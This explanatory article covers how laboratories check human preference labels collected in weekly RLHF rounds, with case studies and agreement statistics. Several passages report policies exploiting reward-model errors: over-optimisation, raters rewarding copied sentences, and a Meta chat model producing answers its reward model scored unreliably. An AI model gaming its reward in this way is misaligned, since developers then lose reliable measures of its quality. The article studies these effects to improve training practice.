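# Quality control of human preference labels collected in weekly rounds

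## How preference labels are gathered in rounds

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model using people's judgments of its answers. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer that a computer could optimise, but most people can read two answers to the same question and say which is better. A person's recorded choice between answers is called a preference label. A second model, the reward model, learns from many of these labels to score any answer. The chat model being trained, called the policy, then learns to produce answers that score well.

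Laboratories usually collect preference labels in rounds. In each round, they sample answers from the current policy, have people label them, and update the reward model and the policy. The labels from one round are called a batch. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which describes practice up to 2026, suppliers commonly deliver a batch a week. Much of this practice is private. Outsiders do not know how much of the newest models' training uses human labels and how much uses labels from other AI systems, and no open model has yet been released with both its human preference data and the methods used to collect them. Public knowledge of how laboratories check labels therefore comes mainly from a handful of papers, several of the most detailed of which date from 2019 to 2022.

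### One comparison, from prompt to policy

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a model at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man who is about to cycle to the beach with a girl asks for tips. In the first model's summary, he is going on a date with someone he met a few days ago and wants to know what to bring and do. In the second model's summary, he is cycling to his first ever date and is a bit nervous and excited.

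A rater on that project first wrote down what each summary seemed to mean without seeing the post, because a reader who already knows the story misses ambiguities. The rater then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary they preferred and how confidently. Written instructions ranked faithfulness to the essence of the post first and style last, and raters learned how to weigh the trade-offs through practice and feedback. Each label consists of the post, the two summaries and the rater's choice.

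The reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. The Bradley-Terry rule, which dates from 1952 and which Meta's engineers were still using in work they published in 2026, connects those numbers to the choice. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

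The predicted chance that a rater picks one summary over another is the logistic function of the difference between their scores. Equal scores give each summary a 50% chance. If the second summary scores 1.5 and the first 0.5, the difference is 1 and the second has a 73% chance of being picked. A difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to every score would not change the predictions, because the differences would stay the same.

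Training adjusts the reward model to make the rater's choice more probable, and the adjustment is larger when the model gave that choice a lower probability. Here the model gave the rater's choice a probability of 73%, so the adjustment to the score difference is small, proportional to 0.27. If the rater had clicked the wrong summary, the adjustment would be proportional to 0.73 and in the wrong direction. A mistaken label on an easy pair therefore causes a larger adjustment than a correct one.

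In the last step, the policy generates summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more likely, with a penalty for straying far from the starting model. No person takes part in this step. Stiennon and colleagues had about 65,000 human comparisons and had the policy generate a million summaries, so the reward model scored about fifteen summaries for each comparison.

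### Why the labels go stale

The reward model's scores are reliable only for answers similar to those the raters compared. As the policy changes, its answers become less like these, and the reward model has to extrapolate. It scores some answers too high and others too low. Because training favours high scores, the policy shifts toward the answers that are scored too high. The scores then rise while the quality people see stalls or falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

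Even with unlimited labels on an old policy's answers, a reward model will generally fit a new policy worse than it could. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves this for reward models that cannot reproduce human judgment exactly, which in practice means all of them. Such a model has to compromise, and labels on the old policy's answers make it favor accuracy on those answers. One remedy is to sample from the new policy and ask people again. Ackermann and colleagues consider that expensive and slow, so they reweight the old labels instead, giving a pair more weight if the current policy is likely to produce it.

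*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compares two policies that the AI company Anthropic trained on about 44,000 comparisons each. For one policy, all the comparisons were of answers from the initial model. For the other, they were split equally among answers from the initial model, answers preselected by an early reward model, and answers from policies that the team updated roughly weekly. Raters preferred the policy trained on the mixed set. Bai, Jones and colleagues note that their pool of raters changed during the project and probably improved, so the newer labels may also have been better.

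Later rounds are also harder to label. On pairs held out of training, Bai and colleagues' final reward model predicted the raters' choices 74% of the time for the initial model's answers, 70% for preselected answers and 67% for the updated policies' answers. As answers improve, the two in a pair tend to be closer in quality, so near-ties become more common.

Not every task needs fresh labels. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that fresh labels were important for summaries but did not help with the simpler task of continuing a passage of fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. For that task, raters were as likely to choose the policy trained on a single early batch as the one trained on fresh labels. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of fresh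 labelling with a large reward model in place of human raters. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but did not disappear, and most of the gains came in the first three rounds.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen successive versions of a social chat model at Meta. For version 12, the reward model scored the new answers above the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from users, an unusually high figure, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testers. In a seven-day trial, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that training had led the chat model to produce answers that the reward model could not score reliably, and it now treats any figure above 65% as a warning.

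### What a round has to contain

A round consists of sampling, labelling, checking, training and evaluation. Sampling means choosing prompts and generating the answers to compare. Bai and colleagues gave raters several versions of the policy at once to keep the answers varied. Nie and colleagues discard pairs that differ too much in length or in the number of emojis, so that the reward model does not learn to score answers by their length.

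Raters can compare two answers or rank several. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs from one reading, which saves a lot of labelling effort, but one inattentive ranking can put 36 related pairs into the data.

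Checking can run alongside labelling or follow it, but it protects the reward model only if it finishes before training. Training usually draws on all the labels collected so far, so a bad label stays in the pool until someone removes it. To evaluate the new policy, people then compare it with the previous one, and a company with a live product may also run a trial on users. At Meta that trial alone takes a week, and the eight versions after the public launch appeared between August 2024 and April 2025, roughly one a month. A team that wants a new round every week has to compress or overlap these steps, but raters cannot start until the policy has generated its answers.

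### Four checks on the labels

One common check is the agreement rate, which measures how often several raters make the same choice on the same comparison. Stiennon and colleagues gave most comparisons to a single rater but drew 10–20% of each rater's questions from a shared pool. Ziegler and colleagues had five people answer 5% of their queries. Two raters choosing at random between two options would still agree half the time, so researchers often report chance-corrected agreement as well. To track change over time, Stiennon and colleagues repeated one kind of comparison in most batches, the initial model's summaries against human-written ones, and checked whether raters' preferences changed. Such anchor comparisons show drift in raters' standards, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still lists among the common sources of error in preference data.

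Test questions are items with a known answer, hidden among the real work. In Ziegler and colleagues' project, the labelling company Scale AI first had a few trusted raters label many items and kept those on which they agreed. It then gave these to freelancers alongside new items and kept a running estimate of each freelancer's reliability. For preference data, a true answer often does not exist, as *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out, so the items that qualify tend to be clear-cut, and the check is a weak measure of how raters handle hard pairs. The questions also become less useful over successive rounds. Scale built them from the initial model's answers, which looked less and less like the real work as the policy changed, so an alert rater could have spotted them.

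In a calibration session, raters label shared items, compare their answers with the researchers' and discuss the differences. Stiennon and colleagues began with paid training in which raters learned, immediately after some comparisons, which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Afterwards they ran a shared chat room and office hours, and occasionally held video calls with individual raters to discuss disagreements. Calibration takes hours of both researchers' and raters' time, but it is the check best suited to changing what raters consider a good answer.

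The last check is to remove weak raters. Stiennon and colleagues kept only trainees who met minimums for speed and agreement with the researchers, and later dismissed the lowest performers. Dismissing a rater prevents only future errors. The rater's earlier labels stay in the data unless someone deletes them, and by then a reward model may have learned from them.

### Why two raters differ

All four checks detect disagreement, either between raters or between a rater and a reference answer. Disagreement has at least three causes, which require different responses.

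Some labels are wrong because the rater slipped or was careless. Bai and colleagues told their raters that lying is not helpful and asked them to reward only answers that were both helpful and honest, but the raters often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work. If one answer to a request for further reading gives three impressive but dead links and another honestly describes where to look, a rater who clicks the links will choose the second, and one who doesn't may well choose the first. A stray mouse click is a random error, as likely to favour one answer as the other, whereas skipping the links is a systematic error because everyone who skips them leans the same way. Two raters who both skip the links will therefore agree with each other.

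Careful raters can disagree when the instructions are unclear. Ziegler and colleagues asked raters to choose summaries that were useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on their own, but the instructions did not mention copying. For a news story about a solar-powered plane held up in China, the human-written summary was two short sentences, while the policy's summary copied its sentences from the article. One rater could reasonably prefer the copied text because it is bound to be accurate, and another could reasonably reject it because it doesn't summarize the article. On news articles, the policy ended up copying whole sentences 98% of the time, and raters preferred its output to the human-written summaries in 84% of cases. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters looked for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy. Prompts can also be unclear. When asked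 to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program), one model introduced itself as a robust and scalable server and another displayed a command line.

That last pair comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which also has a good example of a difference in taste. Someone asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. A rater could prefer either one without making a mistake. If raters split evenly, the best the Bradley-Terry rule can do is give the two answers equal scores, as it would for two answers that everyone finds equally good.

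Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets in which several people had labelled every pair, and found real disagreement on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. They judged that factors such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt had influenced more than three quarters of the disagreements. Factual errors and similar faults in the answers played a part in 14% of disagreements in the first dataset and 24% in the second. The researchers inferred these causes by reading the answers, which would not show that an annotator had read hurriedly or clicked the wrong option, so the method probably understates carelessness. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a review, similarly groups the sources of annotator disagreement into the data, the task and the annotators, and marks which vary systematically and which at random.

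Checks can fix only some causes of disagreement between raters. Test questions can catch careless raters, who can then be removed. A calibration session or a rewritten instruction can settle what counts as a good summary. None of these measures will make two people prefer the same length of answer, and a team that dismisses raters for disagreeing may be selecting for one taste.

The time between collecting labels and training on them limits how well the labels can be checked. Ziegler and colleagues first collected labels continuously, with very fast turnaround, and by the time their system identified a poor rater, some of that rater's labels could already have been used to train the reward model. Partly for this reason, they recommended collecting labels in batches, which leaves time to check them before training. Weekly rounds give up some of that time for speed. When labels go into training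 within days, which checks still work, and which bad labels do they miss?

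## What laboratories report about checking labels between rounds

Laboratories' own accounts of these checks resemble case reports in medicine. Each describes one project in detail, the people who ran it choose what to mention, and there is rarely a comparison group. This makes them weak evidence about which checks work. They are better evidence about when in the schedule each check took place, and in the earliest account, the researchers blamed much of their trouble on that timing.

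### Labels that went straight into training

Ziegler and colleagues labelled and trained at the same time. While their policy practised on two million answers, raters working for Scale AI compared its latest output, four answers at a time. A formula set how many labels had to be in hand before the policy produced its $n$th practice answer:

$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{2{,}000{,}000}\right)^2\right)$$

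$N_0$ is the number of labels collected before training began, and $N$ is the planned total. Halfway through training, $n$ is one million and the last bracket is 0.75, so three quarters of the remaining labels had to be in. If labels fell behind, training paused. To prevent that, the system sent out new requests early enough to keep at least 1,000 waiting with the raters. The reward model was trained once before policy training started and 19 more times during it, each time starting from the original language model and using every label collected so far. A bad label from the first days could therefore affect all twenty reward models. The formula did not account for label quality.

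Scale was responsible for checking the labels. Its system dropped freelancers who did badly on hidden test questions, and could give more of these questions to raters whose reliability was uncertain. Scale also adjusted its checks over time, sometimes comparing labels with a small set that the researchers had made. Customers received the labels without seeing the checks, so they had to trust that the checks remained adequate.

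Some delay is unavoidable with this kind of check. Suppose one item in ten is a test, and a careless rater gets 60% of the tests right while a careful one gets 80%. After 20 tests, the careless rater will have about 12 right and the careful one about 16, a gap just wide enough to act on. By then the careless rater has also labelled 180 real items. If those labels are in a batch that hasn't been used yet, someone can discard them, but in the 2019 system some of them might already have been used to train a reward model.

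Ziegler and colleagues wrote that Scale put significant work into making its checks run at this speed, but that quality was still difficult to maintain over a long period. They often noticed a drop in quality only when a training run had finished, or well after. They did their own audit only after collection was over, when two of the researchers labelled a sample of 100 queries that five raters had already answered and compared the results.

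The failure the researchers regretted most was the raters' preference for copied sentences, described earlier. As a baseline, the team used the first three sentences of each text as a summary. Raters preferred these to the human-written summaries of news articles 89% of the time, and to the trained policy's summaries 60% of the time. The raters had some reason to favor copying, because the researchers judged 29 of 30 of the policy's news summaries to be accurate, compared with 6 of 30 from the initial model. The researchers still considered the preference a problem, and concluded that they had missed it because collecting labels during training made quality control harder.

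The hidden benchmark items most likely failed to expose raters' reliance on copying because they came from the initial model, which seldom copied. Its summaries opened with the first three words of the news article about 10% of the time, compared with 78% for the trained policy. A rater who judged summaries by whether they copied would have seen few test items where this shortcut decided the choice, but more and more real items where it did.

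An earlier version of the project asked raters to score each answer from 1 to 10, which should give more information than a choice between answers. This caused two problems. Scores tended to drift during training as raters adjusted to the answers they were seeing, so a 7 late in training meant something different from a 7 at the start. And when most scores were around 7 and 8, a rater could pass the filter with a simple strategy, such as always answering in that range. Having raters choose the best of several answers avoids both problems, but it also hides any overall improvement or decline, because raters pick a best answer however good or bad the set is.

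In the same project, a code change accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, so the policy learned to produce what raters liked least. The bug also flipped the penalty that keeps the policy's text natural, so the output stayed fluent. Because the instructions told raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the text it had to continue was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished. They suggested a mechanism like the cord that any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull to stop the line. Raters read the policy's output all day and could have used such a mechanism to stop the run.

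Their recommendation to collect labels in batches is sensible given what went wrong, but their experiments did not test it. They had expected to need labels during training, so they asked for fast turnaround on every run, even those that used a single early batch, and had no slower labeling to compare against. The instruction about copying would have been missing on any schedule, although a slower one might have given someone time to notice the omission.

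### Bigger batches and closer contact

Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2019 project, thought its main lesson was that raters and researchers had meant different things by a good summary. They changed the schedule, sending out large batches and retraining in between, and changed how they dealt with the raters.

The team first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few raters to do the same and discussed the disagreements before writing instructions for everyone else. They recruited raters through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge, and put them through the paid training described earlier. Raters were paid by the hour, not by the comparison, so nobody earned more by rushing, although trainees had to reach a minimum speed. The team also built its own labelling website, where raters could explain a decision or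 raise a concern about a question.

When a batch came back, the researchers checked how often raters agreed on the shared items and showed them some of the cases on which they had differed. From time to time the researchers also labelled items themselves, and they used these labels to set a confidence threshold for each rater, since one person's mild preference might be as trustworthy as another's strong one. They chose each threshold so that labels above it should agree with their own 80% of the time on average, and used only those labels to choose between candidate reward models. They did not filter the training labels this way, because doing so had generally made the reward model less accurate.

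The researchers trained four successive versions of the reward model on about 11,000, 42,000, 47,000 and about 65,000 comparisons, with each set including all the earlier ones. They admitted that they had no systematic plan for which policies to sample and chose what seemed best at the time. Still, training four versions over a whole project, compared with twenty in a single training run the year before, left much more time to check labels before using them.

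The anchor comparisons added little work, and raters' preference between the initial model's summaries and the human-written ones stayed roughly constant, within noise.

This is reassuring, with two reservations. First, the measurements were noisy. If each batch holds 500 anchor comparisons, chance alone will typically move the result by about three percentage points from one batch to the next, so a real shift of four or five points could go unnoticed. Second, the anchor comparisons were easy. Raters matched the researchers most often on pairs that set the initial model against a human writer, while pairs from a single trained policy were the hardest. Raters' standards could therefore slip on near-ties without changing the anchor figure. A team could check for this by storing a few hundred hard pairs from an early policy and mixing them into later batches.

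Stiennon and colleagues reported that their raters agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another, which the 2019 team could not report. The slower schedule may not explain the difference, because the new project also used much larger models, showed raters two summaries instead of four, dropped news articles from the training data, and kept only Reddit posts whose human-written summaries fell within a narrow range of lengths. Any of these changes could have made the raters' job easier. The close contact between researchers and raters may have mattered as much as the batches, and it takes a great deal of researchers' time.

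### Choosing raters by their writing

Anthropic worked faster and checked labels less. In the last phase of Bai and colleagues' project, which lasted about five weeks, the team updated the policies that raters talked to about once a week. It collected 22,000 comparisons of helpfulness, or around 4,400 a week. A typical conversation included four comparisons, so this was about 1,100 conversations a week.

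The team invited experienced US workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to hold conversations with its models. It then reviewed the most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data, and chose regular raters by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, rather than by agreement. The researchers reasoned that people who write well and ask interesting questions probably also judge answers well, and that reading a few conversations is easier than measuring the quality of choices. They also hoped that a large and varied set of labels would be about as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one.

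This check suits a weekly schedule. Most of it happens before the rounds begin, so it takes almost no time during the week. It also measures something useful, because the raters wrote the prompts as well as choosing between answers, and dull prompts would have produced dull data. But writing a good question and recognising a good answer are different skills. Someone may ask a searching question about inheritance law because they do not know the answer, and then prefer whichever reply sounds more assured. When the researchers later compared their own choices with the raters', they found lower agreement than other laboratories had reported and called it poor.

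The team applied one filter to every label. Raters marked how strongly they preferred an answer, and the team discarded comparisons at the weakest setting. This removes many near-ties without a second rater or any waiting. However, it relies on raters admitting when they are unsure, and it would miss a hurried rater who always clicks the middle of the scale.

Paying by the task favored speed. Mechanical Turk pays this way, and its workers produced data much faster than those hired through Upwork, whom the team could pay by the hour. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on Upwork, but about 80% of their data came from Mechanical Turk. Keeping in touch with regular workers by email and on Slack, a workplace chat service, helped. Workers pointed out that one kind of model took longer to reply, which cut their hourly earnings, and the team raised the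 pay for conversations with it. Without the raise, raters would have had a reason to rush those conversations.

Some errors came from the task itself. In the part of the project on harmful requests, raters tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour. Early versions of one experiment also asked them to pick the less harmful of the model's two replies. These opposing goals occasionally confused raters, who then picked the wrong reply. Choosing better writers would not have fixed this, and the researchers' remedy was clearer instructions.

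The project also shows why a dependable anchor is useful. When the researchers scored their initial models against one another, the gaps were smaller than in an earlier experiment by the same laboratory. They thought the main cause was a change in how the models generated text, but added that the pool of raters might have changed, or that raters might have come to expect more after weeks with better models. Showing raters the same stored answers in both experiments would have helped to separate these explanations.

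### Entrance tests and fourteen weekly deliveries

Other teams put more of their effort into an entrance test. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors after a screening in which candidates flagged sensitive content, ranked answers, and wrote replies to sensitive prompts. The researchers had already flagged and ranked the same items, and looked for candidates who agreed with them on about three quarters. They also asked candidates which social groups' sensitive speech they felt able to recognise, so that the final group would cover more than one background.

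In 2023, Meta screened annotators for its Llama 2 chat models with four tests in sequence. The first was a 50-minute test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, and candidates needed 90% on the grammar part to continue. The second had 42 questions on sensitive topics and on ranking answers, plus two written answers, and required 80% agreement with Meta's criteria. In the third, candidates graded and ranked answers that Meta's team had already judged, and had to match the team on more than 26 of 31 questions. In the last, they wrote replies to at least six prompts, which Meta's staff scored.

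Meta collected over 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last because Meta kept adding raters and the raters got quicker with practice. The work also became harder, because Meta asked raters to move from simple prompts to complex ones, conversations grew longer, and the share of pairs that raters marked as nearly equal rose sharply as the policy improved.

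Re-checking 10% of the last batch at two minutes per comparison would take researchers about 830 hours, or a week of full-time work for 21 people. Two minutes is optimistic, because the average item in that batch was about 1,000 tokens long, or roughly 750 words. A laboratory can hire a second team to check the first, but somebody then has to keep the second team's standards in line with the researchers'.

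At Meta, skilled content managers read the annotations and approved, corrected or rejected them. Under the published criteria, an approved annotation should fit the conversation, follow the instructions in the prompt, contain no grammar or spelling mistakes, and avoid a list of unsafe subjects. These criteria suit the example answers that Meta's annotators also wrote much better than they suit preference labels, since a choice between two answers has no grammar, and a reviewer can only judge it by reading both answers and choosing again. Meta did not publish an agreement figure that a weekly batch of comparisons had to reach before training. It set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch to test the reward model. A fall in accuracy on these could have been a sign of bad labels, but it could equally have meant that the answers in each pair had become closer in quality.

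Entrance tests of any length are limited because they measure a person once, under test conditions, on answers that someone chose in advance. By the fourteenth week, the raters were comparing different answers to different prompts than those in the test. It is hard to tell from Meta's account how well a good entrance score predicts performance on live work, but a smaller project in Beijing gives a fairly stark indication.

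### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

For *BeaverTails* (2023), Ji, Liu and colleagues at Peking University collected human judgments of how chatbots handle harmful questions. Raters ranked several answers to the same question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A detailed plan for stealing a car could rank first for helpfulness and last for harmlessness.

The labelling company AIJet hired 70 people from about 200 candidates. All 70 had passed an English examination and scored at least 90% on a test marked against the researchers' answers. AIJet's quality-control staff reviewed every item in each finished batch, and then the researchers sampled at least 10%. The researchers accepted the batch if they agreed with at least 90% of the sample. At least two researchers had to inspect a batch before it could be rejected.

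The researchers rejected every batch of labels in the first two weeks. The raters had scored 90% on the entrance test and AIJet's own staff had already approved the labels, yet agreement with the researchers was between 60% and 70%. AIJet urgently asked for several face-to-face meetings. The two sides discussed raters' questions almost daily for much of April and May, and agreement rose to between 88% and 92% over two months.

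Much of the trouble was over what counted as harmless, and the written guidelines could be unintuitive. Under them, if someone asks a chatbot what happened on January 6th and it gives a muddled account of an election in Ukraine, the answer is safe, because the error has nothing to do with safety, law or morality. If the chatbot tells someone that it is fine to eat 4,000 milligrams of salt, the answer is unsafe, because a person might act on it. A conscientious rater could easily mark both as bad. The two sides also differed over how an assistant should talk about subjects such as gun control.

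The researchers eventually changed the question. Raters had at first judged an answer's safety and ranked it in one step. In the new version, they answered yes or no for each of 14 kinds of harm before ranking. Ji and colleagues report that this raised agreement in their quality checks by about 15%, and describe it as a significant factor in the two-month rise. The rest presumably came from practice, the meetings, and work being repeatedly sent back to AIJet. The published figures don't separate these effects, but they do show that a batch check can reveal a bad question as well as bad raters, provided that the researchers read the disagreements instead of just counting them.

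The reliability of a 10% sample depends on the size of the batch, which the researchers do not give. If they check 100 items from a batch of 1,000, a batch with a true agreement rate of 80% has less than a 1% chance of passing. If they check 20 items from a batch of 200, the chance is about one in five. The rule can also reject good work, since a batch of 1,000 with a true rate of exactly 90% will fail by chance about four times in ten. Smaller and more frequent deliveries make the check less reliable unless the researchers sample a larger share.

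The 90% figure also means something different from the agreement rates in other projects. In the larger release of the dataset, where several raters judged most items, two raters gave the same preference only about six times in ten. Researchers would be unlikely to agree with 90% of such labels if everyone were choosing independently. The most plausible explanation is that researchers judge whether a finished label is acceptable, and on a close pair either choice may be. Part of the figure may also come from the yes-or-no questions about harm, which are easier to agree on than rankings. This kind of check can catch plainly wrong work, but it is a loose test of which answer is better, which is what the reward model learns.

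Ji and colleagues did not set the threshold at 100% because they considered that unrealistic and too expensive for the company, and worried that it would impose their own biases on the raters. The same worry applies to lower thresholds, because a company that loses money on rejected batches will teach its raters to predict what the researchers would say.

Rejecting a batch also did fairly little harm in this project, because the answers in its first release all came from one unchanging model, Alpaca-7B. Relabelling delayed a batch but did not make it less useful. In weekly rounds, the policy has changed by the time a batch is relabelled, so the team has to choose between training on labels it has just judged inadequate and training on stale ones. The same group used the 10% sample and the 90% threshold again for a chat model that it trained over three rounds, so the rule can work when the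 policy changes. However, three rounds with already experienced raters is an easier test than fourteen rounds in fourteen weeks. The form of the question mattered in that project too, as the researchers' approval rate fell below 80% when raters gave one overall preference instead of separate ones for helpfulness and safety.

### A six-week contract

Lambert's textbook describes, from the buyer's side, a contract in which a supplier delivers preference labels every week for six weeks. The first weeks are mainly for calibration, and the buyer should expect to discard more of the early data because of quality problems. Most of the data arrives later, once the instructions have settled.

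Six weeks looks short compared with the experience in Beijing. If agreement there had climbed steadily from 65% to 90% over two months, it would have been a little over 80% at the end of the sixth week, and a buyer with the same 90% rule would have rejected every delivery up to then. The comparison is rough because judging harm is unusually contentious, the question itself changed partway through, and a supplier with experience of similar work may need much less time. Even so, a team that plans on six deliveries does not have time to lose two of them and then spend another month raising agreement. In practice it will probably lower its threshold, or accept the early labels and hope that the later ones outweigh them.

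Calibration uses the policy's answers from the first weeks, but the large deliveries come at the end, when the policy has changed and the instructions may no longer cover the cases that raters meet. Stiennon and colleagues could keep their best raters, and what those raters had learned, for the whole project. A buyer on a short contract may have to start over with new raters next time.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much practice has changed since 2023. Nie and colleagues' 2026 account of Meta's social chat model is one of the fuller recent ones, but the safeguards mentioned earlier, its filter on pairs and its warning level for reward-model scores, would not catch a careless rater. Most of the published information on how laboratories pick raters, how many labels they check each week and what share they reject is in papers more than three years old.

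### Fast schedules against slow ones

None of these teams compared a fast labeling schedule with a slow one while keeping everything else equal. The closest to a controlled comparison is Anthropic's experiment with older and newer answers, described earlier. It supports using fresh labels, but it did not vary how long raters had or how carefully anyone checked their labels, so it does not show how rushing affects label quality. Meta's weekly batches differ in size, prompts and raters, so even a full record of label quality by week would not isolate the effect of the deadline.

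Ziegler and colleagues warned that it is "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same raters who supplied its training labels. If those raters have a bad habit, the policy learns to satisfy it, and the raters then report that the policy has improved. In their case, the raters rewarded copied text. Measuring the raters' agreement with the researchers helps somewhat, because it adds a second opinion. But the researchers wrote the instructions, trained the raters and dismissed those who disagreed too often, so high agreement also reflects how well the raters have learned the researchers' preferences. Only people from outside the project, ideally with time to read properly, can judge whether those preferences are sound.

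A fair test of the schedule would be easy to design. A laboratory could randomly divide its raters into two groups and have both label the same batch of answer pairs, one in two days and the other in two weeks. Both groups would get the same instructions and checks, and the slower group's labels would also get whatever extra review the time allowed. The laboratory would then train one reward model on each set of labels and have the resulting policies judged by people who had worked on neither. For a company that already buys labels every week, the main expense would be paying for one batch twice.

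## How often annotators agree

When two people compare the same pair of chatbot answers, they typically pick the same winner about 70% of the time. Laboratories quote such figures to show that their labels are sound, and some use them to approve a batch or dismiss a rater. But careless raters, careful raters judging close pairs, and raters with different preferences can all produce a 70% agreement rate. What the rate means depends on how it was calculated and which pairs were compared.

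### Correcting for luck

Chance-corrected statistics try to remove the agreement that luck alone would produce. If $A$ is the observed agreement rate and $C$ is the rate that guessing would produce, they all have the form

$$\frac{A - C}{1 - C}$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than guessing. The statistics differ in how they estimate $C$.

Cohen's kappa compares two raters and assumes that each would guess in line with their own habits. If one rater picks option $k$ a share $p_k$ of the time and the other a share $q_k$, then $C = \sum_k p_k q_k$. Krippendorff's alpha puts all the labels into one pool, and its $C$ is the chance that two labels drawn from the pool match. It works with any number of raters and tolerates gaps in the data, which suits projects where different people label different items. Gwet's AC1 uses the pooled shares $\pi_k$ of the $K$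 options in another way:

$$C = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k \pi_k(1-\pi_k)$$

This is largest when the labels are evenly spread and shrinks towards zero when nearly all of them are the same.

Suppose two raters each compare a new policy's answers with the old policy's on 100 prompts.

| | Rater 2 prefers the new answer | Rater 2 prefers the old answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1 prefers the new answer** | 80 | 8 |
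| **Rater 1 prefers the old answer** | 8 | 4 |

The two raters agree on 84 of the 100 prompts, and each prefers the new answer on 88. For kappa, the chance agreement $C$ is 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or 0.789, so kappa is 0.24. Alpha is 0.25. For AC1, $C$ is 2 × 0.88 × 0.12, or 0.211, so AC1 is 0.80. The raters' agreement is therefore little better than guessing by kappa and alpha, but good by AC1.

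Which value is fairer depends on why the raters usually pick the new policy, which the table doesn't show. If the new policy is better on almost nine prompts in ten, good raters will agree by picking it, and it would be odd to attribute that agreement to chance. If they pick it out of habit, perhaps because its answers are longer, it is right to discount most of the agreement, as kappa does. Either way, the two raters are poor at identifying the prompts on which the policy got worse. At least one of them preferred the old answer on 20 prompts, but both did on only four.

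These statistics also depend on how a team records the choices. Labelling websites usually shuffle the two answers, so each side of the screen wins about half the time. If the team records the same 100 judgments as "left" and "right" instead of "new" and "old", the agreement rate is still 84%, but $C$ is about 0.5 and all three statistics are near 0.68, which is nearly triple the kappa for "new" and "old".

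On a graded scale, AC1 and Cohen's kappa can be replaced by their weighted versions, AC2 and weighted kappa, which give partial credit for near misses. On a five-point scale, the common quadratic weights penalize a one-step disagreement one-sixteenth as much as a disagreement between the two ends.

### Ties

Many projects let raters say that two answers are equally good, and how these ties are counted can change the agreement rate more than changing the raters does. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 students on a graduate computer science course relabel 720 comparisons from data that Anthropic released. Two students judged each pair and could choose either answer or neither. They gave the same label 59% of the time, or 81% if "no preference" counts as a match for any label. Weighted kappa on the same labels is 0.40.

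In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) report a test at the Chinese company Baichuan in which a group of highly trained in-house annotators and a group hired from the general public labeled the same 209 pairs of answers from one model. The two groups gave the same label on 70% of pairs and picked opposite winners on 4.5%. On the remaining 25.5%, one group picked a winner and the other called a tie. Counting each of those as half a match would give 83% agreement. When the researchers set tied judgments aside, the groups agreed on 77% of pairs and picked opposite winners on 6.5%. These figures don't add up to 100%, so some pairs with a tie on one side evidently remained. Among pairs where both groups picked a winner, agreement was about 92%.

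The same labels can therefore give an agreement rate of 70%, 77%, 83% or 92%. At 70%, the public look like doubtful substitutes for trained staff, but the 92% figure suggests that the two groups seldom contradict each other and mostly differ over whether a gap is big enough to mention. The 92% figure is probably more relevant to a reward model trained only on the winners.

### Reported rates

The table below collects figures from projects described earlier and a few others. WebGPT was an OpenAI model from 2021 that searched the web and answered questions with references. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 are the two datasets in which Zhang and colleagues studied disagreement.

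| Project | Who was compared | On what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Two raters | Best of four story continuations; best of four Reddit summaries | 38%; 46% |
| | A rater and an author | Same | 44%; 38% |
| | Two authors | Same | 62%; 61% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two raters | Training pairs | 72% |
| | A rater and a researcher | Pairs from one early model, ties left out | 77% |
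| | Two researchers | Same | 73% |
| WebGPT | A rater and a researcher | Answers with references, a tie counting as half a match | 74% |
| | Two raters | Same | 73% |
| InstructGPT | Two raters who supplied training labels | Answers to varied prompts | 72.6% |
| | Two raters from a separate group | Same kind of task | 77.3% |
| Anthropic, 2022 | A rater and a researcher | About 320 chat comparisons | About 63% |
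| Llama 2 | Three raters | Final evaluation against other models, seven-point scale | AC2 of 0.37 to 0.55 |
| MultiPref | Four raters | Chat answers | Weighted kappa of 0.27 |
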